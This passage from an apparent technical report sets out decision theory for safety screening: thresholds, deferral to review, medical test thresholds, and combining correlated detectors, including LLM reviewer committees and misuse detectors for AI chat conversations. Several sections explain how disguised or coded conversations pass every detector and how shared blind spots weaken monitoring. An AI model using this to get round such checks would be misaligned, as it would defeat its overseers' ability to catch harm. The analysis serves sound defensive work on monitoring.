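They consider the objection that their reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Their own argument could also be flawed, but even with a 90% chance that it is, a one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in 10 million.

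A second, independent safety argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. If each of the two has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. Defenders of the Large Hadron Collider had three arguments. They argued that black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if stable, neutral black holes could endanger the Earth, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. For an AI developer, a second analysis helps only to the extent that it avoids the assumptions of the first.

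### Does detection stay cheap as losses grow?

One way to avoid flagging everything is to gather better evidence. In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) studies a specialised system that handles familiar tasks itself and has a detector meant to hand off any task where a mistake would be fatal. The expected loss from missed tasks is the frequency of such tasks times the miss rate times L, the loss from one miss. The miss rate must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/L to keep the expected loss constant as L grows. Qian argues, optimistically, that the resources needed to achieve this grow only in proportion to the logarithm of L.

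The argument relies on the Chernoff–Stein bound, which applies to tests that combine many independent observations. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the lowest achievable miss rate after n observations shrinks roughly as exp(−nD), where D measures how well one observation separates dangerous cases from safe ones. Offsetting a thousandfold rise in L with a miss rate a thousand times smaller therefore takes about 6.9/D more observations, whether L starts at a thousand or a million.

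The screening company's yes-or-no detector shows the same pattern. Each silent check divides the odds of danger by 9.9. If the company could run several checks whose errors were independent, each additional one would multiply by 9.9 the largest L at which a conversation that passed them all could be cleared:

| Independent checks, all silent | Flag everything above this L |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99,000 |
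| 2 | 980,000 |
| 3 | 9.7 million |
| 4 | 96 million |

Suppose that one dangerous conversation in a thousand uses a disguise that gets past every check. The likelihood ratio when no check flags anything then can't fall below 0.001, and the boundary stops rising at a cost ratio of about 10 million. Above that ratio, no number of such checks is enough. The number of checks needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the cost ratio only while new checks continue to provide independent evidence.

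Qian proves an extreme version of this. If the detector has the same restricted view as the system it guards, and some fatal tasks look identical to safe ones in that view, the detector will pass both at the same rate. The absence of an alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1. Qian concludes that the detector must not share the system's blind spot. But several detectors that meet this condition could still share a different blind spot. Qian also assumes that tasks arrive independently from one period to the next, and acknowledges that the model leaves out clustered fatal events.

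The logarithm also applies only to running the detector. Qian calculates that the number of labelled fatal examples needed to train it is roughly proportional to L, or to L² if no available detector catches every fatal case. For instance, showing with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million dangerous examples without a miss. Qian observes that a well-run system stops producing such examples, so they have to come from history, simulation or other systems' failures. Simulated examples may lack the disguises that real attackers would use.

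Qian proposes instead to limit the damage a miss can do, for example by capping what an automated agent may spend. A detector can then be good enough even if its miss rate stays the same. The cap works only if it holds when the detector fails, and a developer can't impose one after publishing a model's weights.

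## Testing further or deferring as a third choice

Someone who can't tell whether a case is dangerous may be able to investigate further before deciding. The screening company can have an employee read a flagged conversation, and the developer can postpone a release to run another test. Both are forms of deferral, which the basic cost table left out.

Suppose that deferral costs d and always reveals the truth. Let B stand for M − A, the benefit of a correct alarm over a miss, and H for F − S, the harm of a false alarm compared with a correct pass. L is then B/H. When the probability of danger is p, the three choices have these expected costs, counted on top of what the right choice would have cost:

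| Choice | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|
| Pass | pB |
| Alarm | (1−p)H |
| Defer | d |

Deferring is cheaper than passing when p is above d/B, and cheaper than an alarm when p is below 1 − d/H. It is therefore the best choice when

d/B < p < 1 − d/H.

If a miss costs the company 1,000, a false alarm 10 and a review 1, it should review every conversation with a probability of danger between 0.1% and 90%. Without reviews, it would raise an alarm whenever the probability exceeded about 1%. A conversation with a 50% probability would then trigger an alarm at an expected cost of 5, five times the cost of a review.

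As d rises, the two limits move towards each other. They meet when

d = BH/(B + H),

which is 9.9 here. This is also the expected cost of an immediate decision at the single threshold, where deciding without more information is most expensive. If deferral costs more than that, the range is empty. Since BH/(B + H) is always smaller than H, deferral has to be cheaper than a false alarm, however terrible a miss would be. Otherwise the company might as well raise the alarm.

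The cost of deferral includes whatever is lost by waiting. In *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, Tortorella (2000) tested a neural network that diagnosed diabetes and could defer doubtful patients. Each deferral had a cost of 12.5 units and gave up the benefit of a correct diagnosis. Deferral was worthwhile under only three of the seven sets of costs, those with the highest error costs relative to that benefit. In one of these, the network deferred 49% of patients and the average loss per patient fell from 7.2 units to 4.0.

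### Chow's reject rule

Engineers call deferral a "reject option", because the machine declines to classify the case. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for using it, following a 1957 paper on character recognition. The rule treats all errors as equally costly. If an error costs 1 and a deferral costs c, the general range becomes

c < p < 1 − c.

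The machine therefore defers unless its more probable answer has a probability of at least 1 − c. It should never defer if c is one half or more, because the expected cost of guessing between two answers is at most one half. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes that Chow's single threshold depends on these equal costs, and that unequal costs give two thresholds.

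Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the deferral rate. A decision on a case at the edge of the deferral range has probability c of being wrong. If c is 10% and a slight increase in c moves 1% of all cases from deferral to decision, the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points. If the probabilities are correct, adding up these steps gives the error rate without anyone having to check the answers.

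The rule doesn't need every probability to be exactly right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same choice. But an estimate that falls on the wrong side of a limit can lead to the wrong choice.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed how this happens with two overlapping classes. In their example, the classifier overestimates the probability of the first class where the two overlap, and so underestimates that of the second. It assigns some cases to the first class that it should defer, and defers some cases from the second class that it should accept. Raising the threshold shared by both classes would fix the first problem but worsen the second. Fumera and colleagues instead gave each class its own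 threshold, higher for the first and lower for the second.

They tested this on 10,944 pixels from satellite-style optical and radar images of farmland near an English village. Two classifiers sorted the pixels into sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. At every deferral rate up to 20%, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule. However, Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to measure accuracy. Chow's rule is the special case where all the thresholds are equal, so separate thresholds chosen on that data would be expected to do at least as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to new images.

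Another approach is to choose both thresholds from error rates measured on labelled cases, as Tortorella did with the ROC curve. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) cites studies in which this worked better than Chow's rule on real data.

### When the score can't show which cases to defer

Adjusting thresholds helps only if the score ranks the doubtful cases usefully. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri give an example with cases arranged along a line. The best simple classifier answers "yes" to the right of a dividing point and "no" to the left, but the unpredictable cases are at the far left. A rule that treats distance from the dividing point as confidence would defer the cases closest to it, which are the wrong ones.

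A detector that counts threatening words could miss a dangerous conversation held in coded language. The conversation would contain no such words, so it would score far below the alarm threshold and look safe. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes deferring ambiguous cases from deferring cases too unlike the training data. The coded conversation should be deferred for the second reason, which a threshold on the danger score doesn't test for.

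Cortes and colleagues therefore train a separate function to decide when to defer. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, extend the method to more than two classes and show that it can be added to an already trained classifier without retraining it. In their experiments on standard image collections, this two-stage version consistently beat methods that treat "defer" as one more possible answer.

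A separate function isn't always necessary. According to *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023), the special training is only needed when the available classifiers are too simple to include the best possible one. A large neural network may come close enough to the best one, but it would still have to produce reliable probabilities for cases like the coded conversation.

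### Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds

Doctors choose between doing nothing, testing and treating. In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer considered a doctor who has no further test available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their treatment threshold as

1/(1 + B/H),

where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. It is the single probability threshold, 1/(1 + L), in medical terms.

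*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, describes patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many physicians say they would start treatment if the probability of a clot were only 5% to 10%, which implies a cost ratio between 9 and 19.

Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Their model has two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and let the result decide.

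Unlike the ideal deferral above, a medical test makes mistakes and may harm the patient. Let t be its own cost, including any harm. Its expected cost is then

p × (1 − hit rate) × B + (1−p) × false-alarm rate × H + t.

Setting this equal to pB, the cost of doing nothing, gives the testing threshold:

(false-alarm rate × H + t) / (false-alarm rate × H + hit rate × B).

Setting it equal to (1−p)H, the cost of treating everyone, gives the test-treatment threshold:

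[(1 − false-alarm rate) × H − t] / [(1 − false-alarm rate) × H + (1 − hit rate) × B].

For a perfect test, these reduce to t/B and 1 − t/H, the limits for deferral.

The primer describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. If treatment is worthwhile above a disease probability of 20%, L is 4. Ignoring the harm of the test for now, the testing threshold is 0.15/(0.15 + 2.8), or about 5%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.85/(0.85 + 1.2), or about 41%.

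Consider three patients:

- A patient with no symptoms has a 0.1% chance of disease. A positive result would raise that to about 0.5%, so the doctor should do nothing.
- A patient with a 30% chance would have a 67% chance after a positive result and 13% after a negative one. These are on opposite sides of 20%, so the doctor should test.
- A patient with typical angina, a chest pain closely linked to exertion, has a 90% chance. A negative result would lower that only to 76%, so the doctor should treat without testing.

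A more accurate test can change the decision for more patients, so it widens the middle range. The harm of the test narrows the range from both ends. The table measures that harm as a fraction of the harm of treating a healthy patient, with L still at 4:

| Harm of the test | Exercise test (70% hits, 15% false alarms) | Better test (90% hits, 10% false alarms) | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% to 41% | 3% to 69% | 0% to 100% |
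| 0.1 | 8% to 37% | 5% to 62% | 2.5% to 90% |
| 0.4 | 19% to 22% | 14% to 38% | 10% to 60% |

The range disappears when t reaches

(hit rate − false-alarm rate) × BH/(B + H).

For the exercise test, that happens at a harm of 0.44.

### Counting the same outcome twice

The thresholds assume that the probability of disease and the costs of the outcomes are separate quantities. Djulbegovic and colleagues object that doctors often define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent. The risk of that event can then enter the calculation twice, as the probability of disease and as part of the benefit of treatment.

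Their example is an anticoagulant for patients who have already had a blood clot. In a trial, clots recurred in 7.1% of patients on a placebo and 1.3% of patients on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. Djulbegovic and colleagues put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. Treating a clot and a bleed as equally bad, they calculated the classic threshold as

0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071) = 83%.

A doctor who takes "disease" to mean a recurrent clot would conclude that the drug is worthwhile only for patients with at least an 83% chance of recurrence. Few patients have a risk anywhere near that high.

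To repair the model, Djulbegovic and colleagues treat the diagnosis as certain, since every patient in the trial already had the underlying tendency to clot. They then solve for the risk of recurrence at which treatment becomes worthwhile:

0.048 / 0.812 = 5.9%.

The average placebo patient's risk of 7.1% is above this threshold, so treatment is justified. If patients consider a bleed three quarters as bad as a clot, the threshold falls to 4.4%.

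The two results don't conflict. If 7.1% is the risk of a clot for someone who has the tendency, the drug is worthwhile once the chance of having the tendency is above 83%, and for these patients that chance is 100%. It is a mistake to compare 83% with the risk of recurrence. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that there is no reason to test for the underlying condition once it is certain, so the testing thresholds don't apply either.

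An AI developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being able to help someone build a weapon and, if it can, releasing it has a 5% chance of leading to an attack. If "dangerous" means having the capability, p is 10% and the expected harm from a miss is 5% of the harm from an attack. If it means that release would lead to an attack, p is 0.5% and the harm from a miss is the full harm from an attack. Combining a p of 0.5% with the reduced harm would count the 5% twice and understate the expected harm twentyfold.

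### A flagged conversation and a model release

Each day, the company's detector catches 90 of 100 dangerous conversations and also flags 9,999 safe ones, so an alarm means a 0.9% probability of danger. With costs of 1,000 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, that is just below the single threshold, so the company shouldn't close an account on an alarm alone. It is well above 0.1%, however, so paying 1 for a review is worthwhile. The day's million conversations give these totals:

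| Policy | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Pass everything | 100,000 |
| Act on every alarm | 110,000 |
| Review every alarm, with perfect reviewers | 20,100 |
| Review every alarm, with reviewers who catch 90% of dangerous cases and wrongly condemn 10% of safe ones | 39,100 |

Even fallible reviewers cut the cost by more than half. The last row assumes that reviewers are no more likely to miss a dangerous conversation, or to condemn a safe one, because the detector flagged it. The primer notes that doctors seldom check the equivalent assumption when they use one medical test after another.

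If reviewers are scarce, the company may not know what price to put on their time. It can instead limit the average loss from decided cases or set a minimum share of cases to decide. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) prove in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as setting a price for deferral. Under that rule, the company ranks conversations by the expected loss from deciding them immediately and defers those with the highest expected loss.

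With these error costs, and reviewers who make no mistakes, the conversations most worth reviewing are those with about a 1% probability of danger. A conversation with a 0.5% probability is as worth reviewing as one with a 50% probability, because deciding immediately has an expected cost of 5 in both cases. Sending reviewers only the highest-scoring conversations would therefore waste some of their time.

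Suppose the developer faces the same costs: 1,000 for releasing a dangerous model, 10 for shelving a safe one and 1 for a further test, including the delay. The probability of danger after the first test raised an alarm was 31%, low enough to justify a perfect further test, which would be worthwhile at any probability up to 90%.

But suppose the test is an expert campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The test-treatment threshold is then only 7.3%. The probability that the model is dangerous is 31%, so the developer should shelve it without running the campaign. A failed campaign would lower that probability to 4.7%, still above the single threshold of 1% for release. The campaign would be worth running only if it caught more than about 98.3% of dangerous models.

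The same accuracy is good enough for the company's reviewers because their probability of danger after an alarm is much lower. When missing a dangerous system would be very harmful, a further test helps someone who already suspects danger only if the test rarely misses.

### Deciding which kidneys to send out of sequence

Both applications treat p as known. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that defers when its estimate of p is too uncertain. The system deals with kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, nearly 30% of which are never transplanted. Organisations normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, but it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept it. They can offer it out of sequence to place it faster, but this bypasses patients higher on the list.

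The system estimates the probability that a kidney is hard to place, meaning no one would accept it within the first 100 offers. Pollack and colleagues treated leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence as twice as bad as moving an easy-to-place one out of it. L is therefore 2, and the system should send a kidney out of sequence when the probability is above one third.

Two models, a decision tree and a set of rules taken from a larger collection of trees, each give a 99% confidence interval for that probability. A model recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. The system defers if neither model makes a recommendation or if the two disagree. On 21,574 kidneys that the models had not seen in training, the results were:

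| Outcome | Share of kidneys | Average cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models recommended the same action | 79.4% | 0.114 |
| Only one model made a recommendation | 14.2% | 0.287 (tree) or 0.267 (rules) |
| Deferred | 6.5% | 0.202 |

(A hard-to-place kidney left in the normal sequence costs 1.)

The system therefore decided 93.5% of cases. Of the better-quality kidneys that were historically discarded, it would have sent 70.1% out of sequence, though this doesn't show how many would have been transplanted.

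The system decided cases in which only one model made a recommendation, even though errors cost more in those cases than in the ones it deferred. It did so because its rule depends on uncertainty about the probability and doesn't include the cost of deferral. For one group of kidneys, the tree's interval for the probability of being hard to place ran from 33.7% to 50.1%. Because the lower end was just above one third, the system sent them out of sequence. But if the true probability were in the middle of that interval, the decision would have an expected cost of about 0.29, close to the maximum of 0.33. Under the two-threshold rule, a review that settled whether the kidneys were hard to place would have been worthwhile at any cost below 0.29.

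Pollack and colleagues also measured success against past acceptances, which may have been mistaken. They had an AI agent compare the system's 113 rules with medical research. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may do better than past refusals imply.

In the study, a more complex model, not a human, made the decisions about the deferred kidneys. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 85% for the kidneys on which both simpler models agreed. No one has measured the cost or accuracy of human review for this system, and both determine how wide the deferral range should be.

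## Combining several correlated warning signs

The screening company may run several detectors on the same conversation, and the developer may have results from several tests of the same model. To apply the threshold rule, they have to combine these signs into one likelihood ratio and compare it with β. If the signs are independent, they can multiply the separate likelihood ratios.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. Adding it to the log-odds before the evidence gives the log-odds after it. Good worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where codebreakers added up such weights to break the German naval Enigma. Turing measured the weights in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. One deciban is a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, which Good thought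 was about the smallest weight a person can perceive.

Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. Each six has a likelihood ratio of 2, or 3 decibans in favour of loading. Any other result has a likelihood ratio of 4/5, or 1 deciban against. Twenty throws with ten sixes therefore add up to 20 decibans in favour of loading, a likelihood ratio of about 100.

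### When the same evidence counts twice

The independence has to hold among dangerous cases and, separately, among safe ones. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, call this conditional independence. For two signs x and y it means that

P(x and y if dangerous) = P(x if dangerous) × P(y if dangerous),

and likewise if the case is safe. Two good detectors will often agree across all conversations because both respond to danger, and that agreement causes no problem. Multiplying goes wrong when they flag the same safe conversations or miss the same dangerous ones.

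Suppose the company buys a second detector with the same hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 1%. It is nearly a copy of the first. In 95% of conversations it repeats the first detector's answer, and in the rest it gives an independent one. The table shows what the company would conclude from two matching answers, with one conversation in 10,000 dangerous:

| | Likelihood ratio if multiplied | Correct likelihood ratio | Probability of danger if multiplied | Correct probability |
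|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alarm | 8,100 | 94 | 45% | 0.9% |
| Both stay silent | 0.010 | 0.097 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

With L at 10, the probability threshold is 9%. A company that multiplied the two likelihood ratios would act whenever both detectors raised an alarm, although about 106 of these double alarms would be false for each correct one. It would also be too reassured when both detectors stayed silent. Above a certain cost ratio, the company should flag everything. A second independent check raised that ratio from 99,000 to 980,000, but this near-copy of the first check raises it only to about 104,000.

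Weights of evidence still add up when signs are dependent, if each new weight accounts for the signs already counted. After a first alarm, the near-copy also raises an alarm in 99.5% of dangerous conversations and 95.05% of safe ones. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1.05, so it adds 0.2 decibans instead of 19.5, and an exact copy would add none.

*The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) argues that jurors should not hold it against defendants that they are on trial, because the evidence in court overlaps with the reasons for charging them. An employee reviewing a flagged conversation could make the same mistake by counting the flag as further evidence on top of the threatening words that triggered it.

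### What ten correlated signs are worth

For normally distributed scores, a short calculation shows how much correlation weakens the combined evidence. Suppose there are n signs, each with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and an average of 0 in safe cases and d′ in dangerous ones. Within each group, any two signs have a correlation of ρ. Since the signs are interchangeable, the best combined score is their sum.

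The averages of the sum in the two groups differ by nd′. Its variance is n, from the signs themselves, plus n(n−1)ρ, from the pairs. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives

combined d′ = d′ × √(n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]).

The fraction under the root is the effective number of signs, the same quantity that measures the information in a test full of similar prompts. As n grows it approaches 1/ρ, so the combined d′ can never exceed d′/√ρ. For signs with a d′ of 1, the formula gives:

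| Number of signs | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.29 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 3.03 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.16 | 1.41 | 1.05 |

Ten signs with a correlation of 0.5 are no more informative than two with a correlation of 0.1. If β is 2, the best cut-off for a single sign catches 42% of dangerous cases. Ten independent signs catch 91%, but ten with a correlation of 0.5 catch only 56%.

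In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the more general problem of several sources estimating an unknown quantity with correlated errors. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Their upper bounds on the precision of such a set "tend to be remarkably low", and the value of adding another source can fall quickly.

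Even a large total weight of evidence can mislead. Turing showed that when the weight of evidence is normally distributed and measured in natural logarithms, its variance is twice its average. Good calls this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" because it means evidence can easily point the wrong way. A single sign with a d′ of 1 favours safety in 31% of dangerous cases. Ten such signs combined do so in 6% of dangerous cases if they are independent, but in 25% if each pair has a correlation of 0.5.

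Correlation also changes the best threshold. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of normally distributed, equally correlated signs overstates the weight of evidence (the log of the likelihood ratio) by a factor of 1 + (n−1)ρ, which is 5.5 for ten signs with ρ = 0.5. A calculated likelihood ratio of 1,000 should then be about 3.5. If β is 10, the company should raise an alarm when the ten scores average at least 1.77, but multiplying would lower that cut-off to 0.73. The company would expect to flag 1% of safe cases but would actually flag 16%, enough false alarms that it would do better to ignore the signs altogether.

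### Weighting detectors that answer yes or no

Many detectors report only whether they raised an alarm. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best way to combine such answers when the errors are independent. Each detector that raises an alarm adds

ln(hit rate / false-alarm rate)

to a total, and each silent one adds

ln[(1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)],

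which is negative for any useful detector. The decision-maker raises the alarm when the total exceeds ln β.

Under this rule, one good detector can outweigh two weaker ones. An alarm from the company's original detector has a likelihood ratio of 90. If two independent detectors with hit rates of 80% and false-alarm rates of 10% don't raise an alarm, each missing alarm divides that ratio by 4.5, so the combined ratio is 4.4. The evidence still favours danger, although a majority vote would classify the conversation as safe.

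When all the detectors are equally good, only the number of alarms matters, so the rule becomes a vote. The number of votes needed depends on β, and therefore on the base rate and the cost ratio. For five independent detectors with hit rates of 80% and false-alarm rates of 10%, and one case in 1,000 dangerous, the best rules are:

| L | Alarms needed out of five |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 3 |
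| 1,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 |

A simple majority is best only when L is between about 40 and 1,400. If danger were ten times rarer, both limits would be about ten times higher.

Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, show how much voting can help when sensors err independently. If four sensors each have a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, requiring at least two alarms gives a combined hit rate of 99.95% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. They also proved that two equally good sensors can't raise the hit rate at an unchanged false-alarm rate, so at least three are needed. But yes-or-no answers discard information. With normally distributed readings, pooling the raw data from the same four sensors would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and slightly raise the hit rate.

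### Committees of AI agents

AI developers increasingly ask several language models to review the same piece of work. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how much such reviewers' mistakes overlap. They gave 28 models 1,557 items to approve or reject. The items were factual claims with evidence, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Roughly half were bad, some because the researchers had planted an error. Each model voted four times on each item, for a total of 174,384 votes.

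Repeated votes by the same model were almost useless as independent checks. Li and Hai assumed that each vote depends on an underlying score and estimated the correlations between those scores. For repeated votes by one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking a majority of three such votes hardly reduced the loss from errors. For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, though individual pairs of models could have quite different correlations on the two kinds of item.

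Correlations this high limit how much a larger committee can reduce the error rate. If every member is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even an infinitely large committee that votes by majority is wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one member. In the study's data, enlarging random committees from 3 to 25 members reduced the loss on three of the four tasks. It increased the loss on the fourth, mathematics, where many small models did little better than chance.

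Li and Hai then chose the number of approvals a committee should require. They estimated error rates and correlations on half the items and tested the choice on the other half, with β between 1/4 and 4. On a scale where rejecting everything scores 100, the average losses were:

| How the number of votes was chosen | Loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| From costs and error rates, assuming independence | 52.50 |
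| From costs, error rates and correlations | 50.77 |

Accounting for correlations changed the best number of votes in 41% of cases, but it provided only 18% of the improvement over a majority vote. The rest came from fitting the threshold to the costs and the members' error rates. Correlation may matter more when β is extreme, because the decision then depends on nearly unanimous votes, and assuming independence overstates the weight of those votes most.

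If errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of safety than approval by all but one. Li and Hai show this for a committee of nine. In a simpler example, 5% of dangerous conversations use a disguise that fools all nine reviewers. Otherwise, each reviewer independently approves 75% of safe conversations and 25% of dangerous ones. If eight approve, the odds of danger fall by a factor of about 2,300, since the one objection rules out the disguise. If all nine approve, the odds fall by only a third. The company might therefore need to pass a conversation with eight approvals and investigate one with nine, which no single vote threshold can do.

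The models in the main experiment gave immediate verdicts. When Li and Hai let models reason first, the correlation on bad items between the same pairs of open-weight models fell by 0.19 for factual claims and 0.11 for misconceptions. For the eight models reached through commercial services, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the estimates were too imprecise to show a change.

### An ensemble with nine times the false alarms

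A combined detector can also do worse than one of its parts. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) built a system to recognise AI-generated images by combining five scores from three detectors, using a model they had trained on a separate collection of images. They tested it on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 synthetic faces.

The ensemble and its best single component were each right 94.7% of the time, but they made different errors:

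| | Hit rate | False alarms per 1,000 real photographs | Precision if 1% of images are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best component | 90.1% | 7 | 56.5% |
| Ensemble | 96.0% | 66 | 12.8% |

The ensemble's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times the component's. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 5.9 percentage points higher, a slope of 1, so the ensemble is preferable only when β is below 1. If 1% of images are synthetic, that requires L to exceed 99. The two had equal accuracy on a balanced test, which hid this difference. The ensemble's threshold was only part of the problem, because the component was still more accurate after Singh and colleagues chose a new threshold for each.

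Retraining the combined detector on faces raised its accuracy to 98.05%, higher than that of the best single detector even after that detector was recalibrated on the same data. These accuracies may be inflated for every detector, because the real and synthetic images had different compression settings, which were enough to tell them apart without looking at the picture. On a second set of 80 screenshots, neither the combined detector nor any single detector was clearly better than chance. Combining detectors gives little protection when they all depend on the same missing clue.

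Three of the five scores came from versions of one detector that prepared images in the same way. When Singh and colleagues submitted a strip 4,096 pixels wide and 3 high, all three versions failed to return a score. The other two scores indicated a real image, yet the ensemble gave a 99.9% probability that it was synthetic, because its combining model had not been trained to handle missing scores. Singh and colleagues recommend a fixed rule that withholds a verdict unless at least two types of detector have returned a score. Two types did so for the strip, and averaging their scores gave the right answer.

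### What the remedies need in dangerous cases

The most complete remedy is to model how all the signs behave together. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to dependent detectors, but needs the correlations among every pair, every three and so on. The table counts what the company would have to estimate about dangerous cases for ten yes-or-no detectors:

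| Method | Quantities to estimate |
|---|---|
| Every combination of answers | 1,023 |
| Hit rates and pairwise correlations, with normal underlying scores | 55 |
| Hit rates and one shared correlation | 11 |

A million conversations contain only about 100 dangerous ones, so the company cannot use the first method unless it can collect examples over a long time. Li and Hai used the second method, with about 80 to 100 bad items per task for estimation. Even then, 77% of their estimated correlation matrices needed adjustment because no set of real scores could have produced them. Li and Hai also could not reliably estimate correlations for models that approved or rejected nearly everything.

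A sign that is worthless alone can still improve a joint model. Suppose dangerous and harmless conversations have the same average length, but longer conversations contain more threatening words in both groups. Length then has a d′ of 0, but subtracting its effect from the word count makes the count more informative. If the word count has a d′ of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with length, the combined d′ is 1.15. Replacing length with a second word-counting detector that also has a d′ of 1 and the same correlation would give the same result.

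A combined score can be learned from labelled cases without describing the whole distribution. Swets and colleagues explain that statistical prediction rules avoid double counting by weighting each item according to the information it adds to the others. A simple weighted sum of ten signs has only eleven numbers to fit. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, such a sum did as well as a more complex model when they fitted both to the faces. But they had 1,000 synthetic faces to learn from, and the failure of the original ensemble suggests that examples from a different setting are a poor substitute.

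When labelled cases are scarce, the company can instead divide the summed weight of evidence by 1 + (n−1)ρ, for n signs with correlation ρ. This is exact for normally distributed signs that are equally good and equally correlated, and a rough approximation otherwise. For two alarms with likelihood ratios of 90, a ρ of 0.6 reduces the combined ratio from 8,100 to about 280. If the second detector is the near-copy described above, that is still about three times the correct ratio of 94. Assuming a correlation of 1 would give 90, which is much closer.

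The amount of dangerous data needed also depends on which result the company wants to interpret. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two alarms overstated the evidence of danger mainly because the detectors flagged the same safe conversations. Safe conversations are plentiful, so a company can measure that overlap and correct for it early. When both detectors gave a clean result, multiplying the ratios overstated the evidence of safety because the detectors missed the same dangerous conversations. Those are rare, so a developer who relies on several clean tests of a new model will need much longer to learn how much the results are worth together.

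Some methods try to work without labels. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* estimates each detector's error rates by comparing its output with the combined output of the others. If most of the detectors miss the same kinds of cases, this comparison will count those misses as correct.

The remaining approach is to choose signs that fail for different reasons, such as a detector that reads the text and a record of what the user did afterwards. This can help more than adding detectors of the same kind, since lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the ceiling on the combined d′ from 1.41 to 3.16. Using models from different developers may not be enough. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear difference between the correlation within model families and the correlation across them.

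Dangerous examples aren't needed to choose such signs, but they are needed to check the choice. If two detectors each miss 10% of dangerous conversations, both will miss the same conversation 1% of the time if their errors are independent, and almost 10% of the time if the detectors are near-copies. A hundred dangerous examples are enough to notice that difference. Distinguishing a 1% rate of shared misses from a 2% rate takes about a thousand, and the rate may change once users start looking for wording that gets past both detectors.

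## Setting a threshold when the prior is disputed: surveys and robust rules

The screening company can largely settle a dispute about its base rate by sampling more conversations, but the developer of a new model has to rely on people's judgements, which differ enormously.

### How far estimates of AI danger diverge

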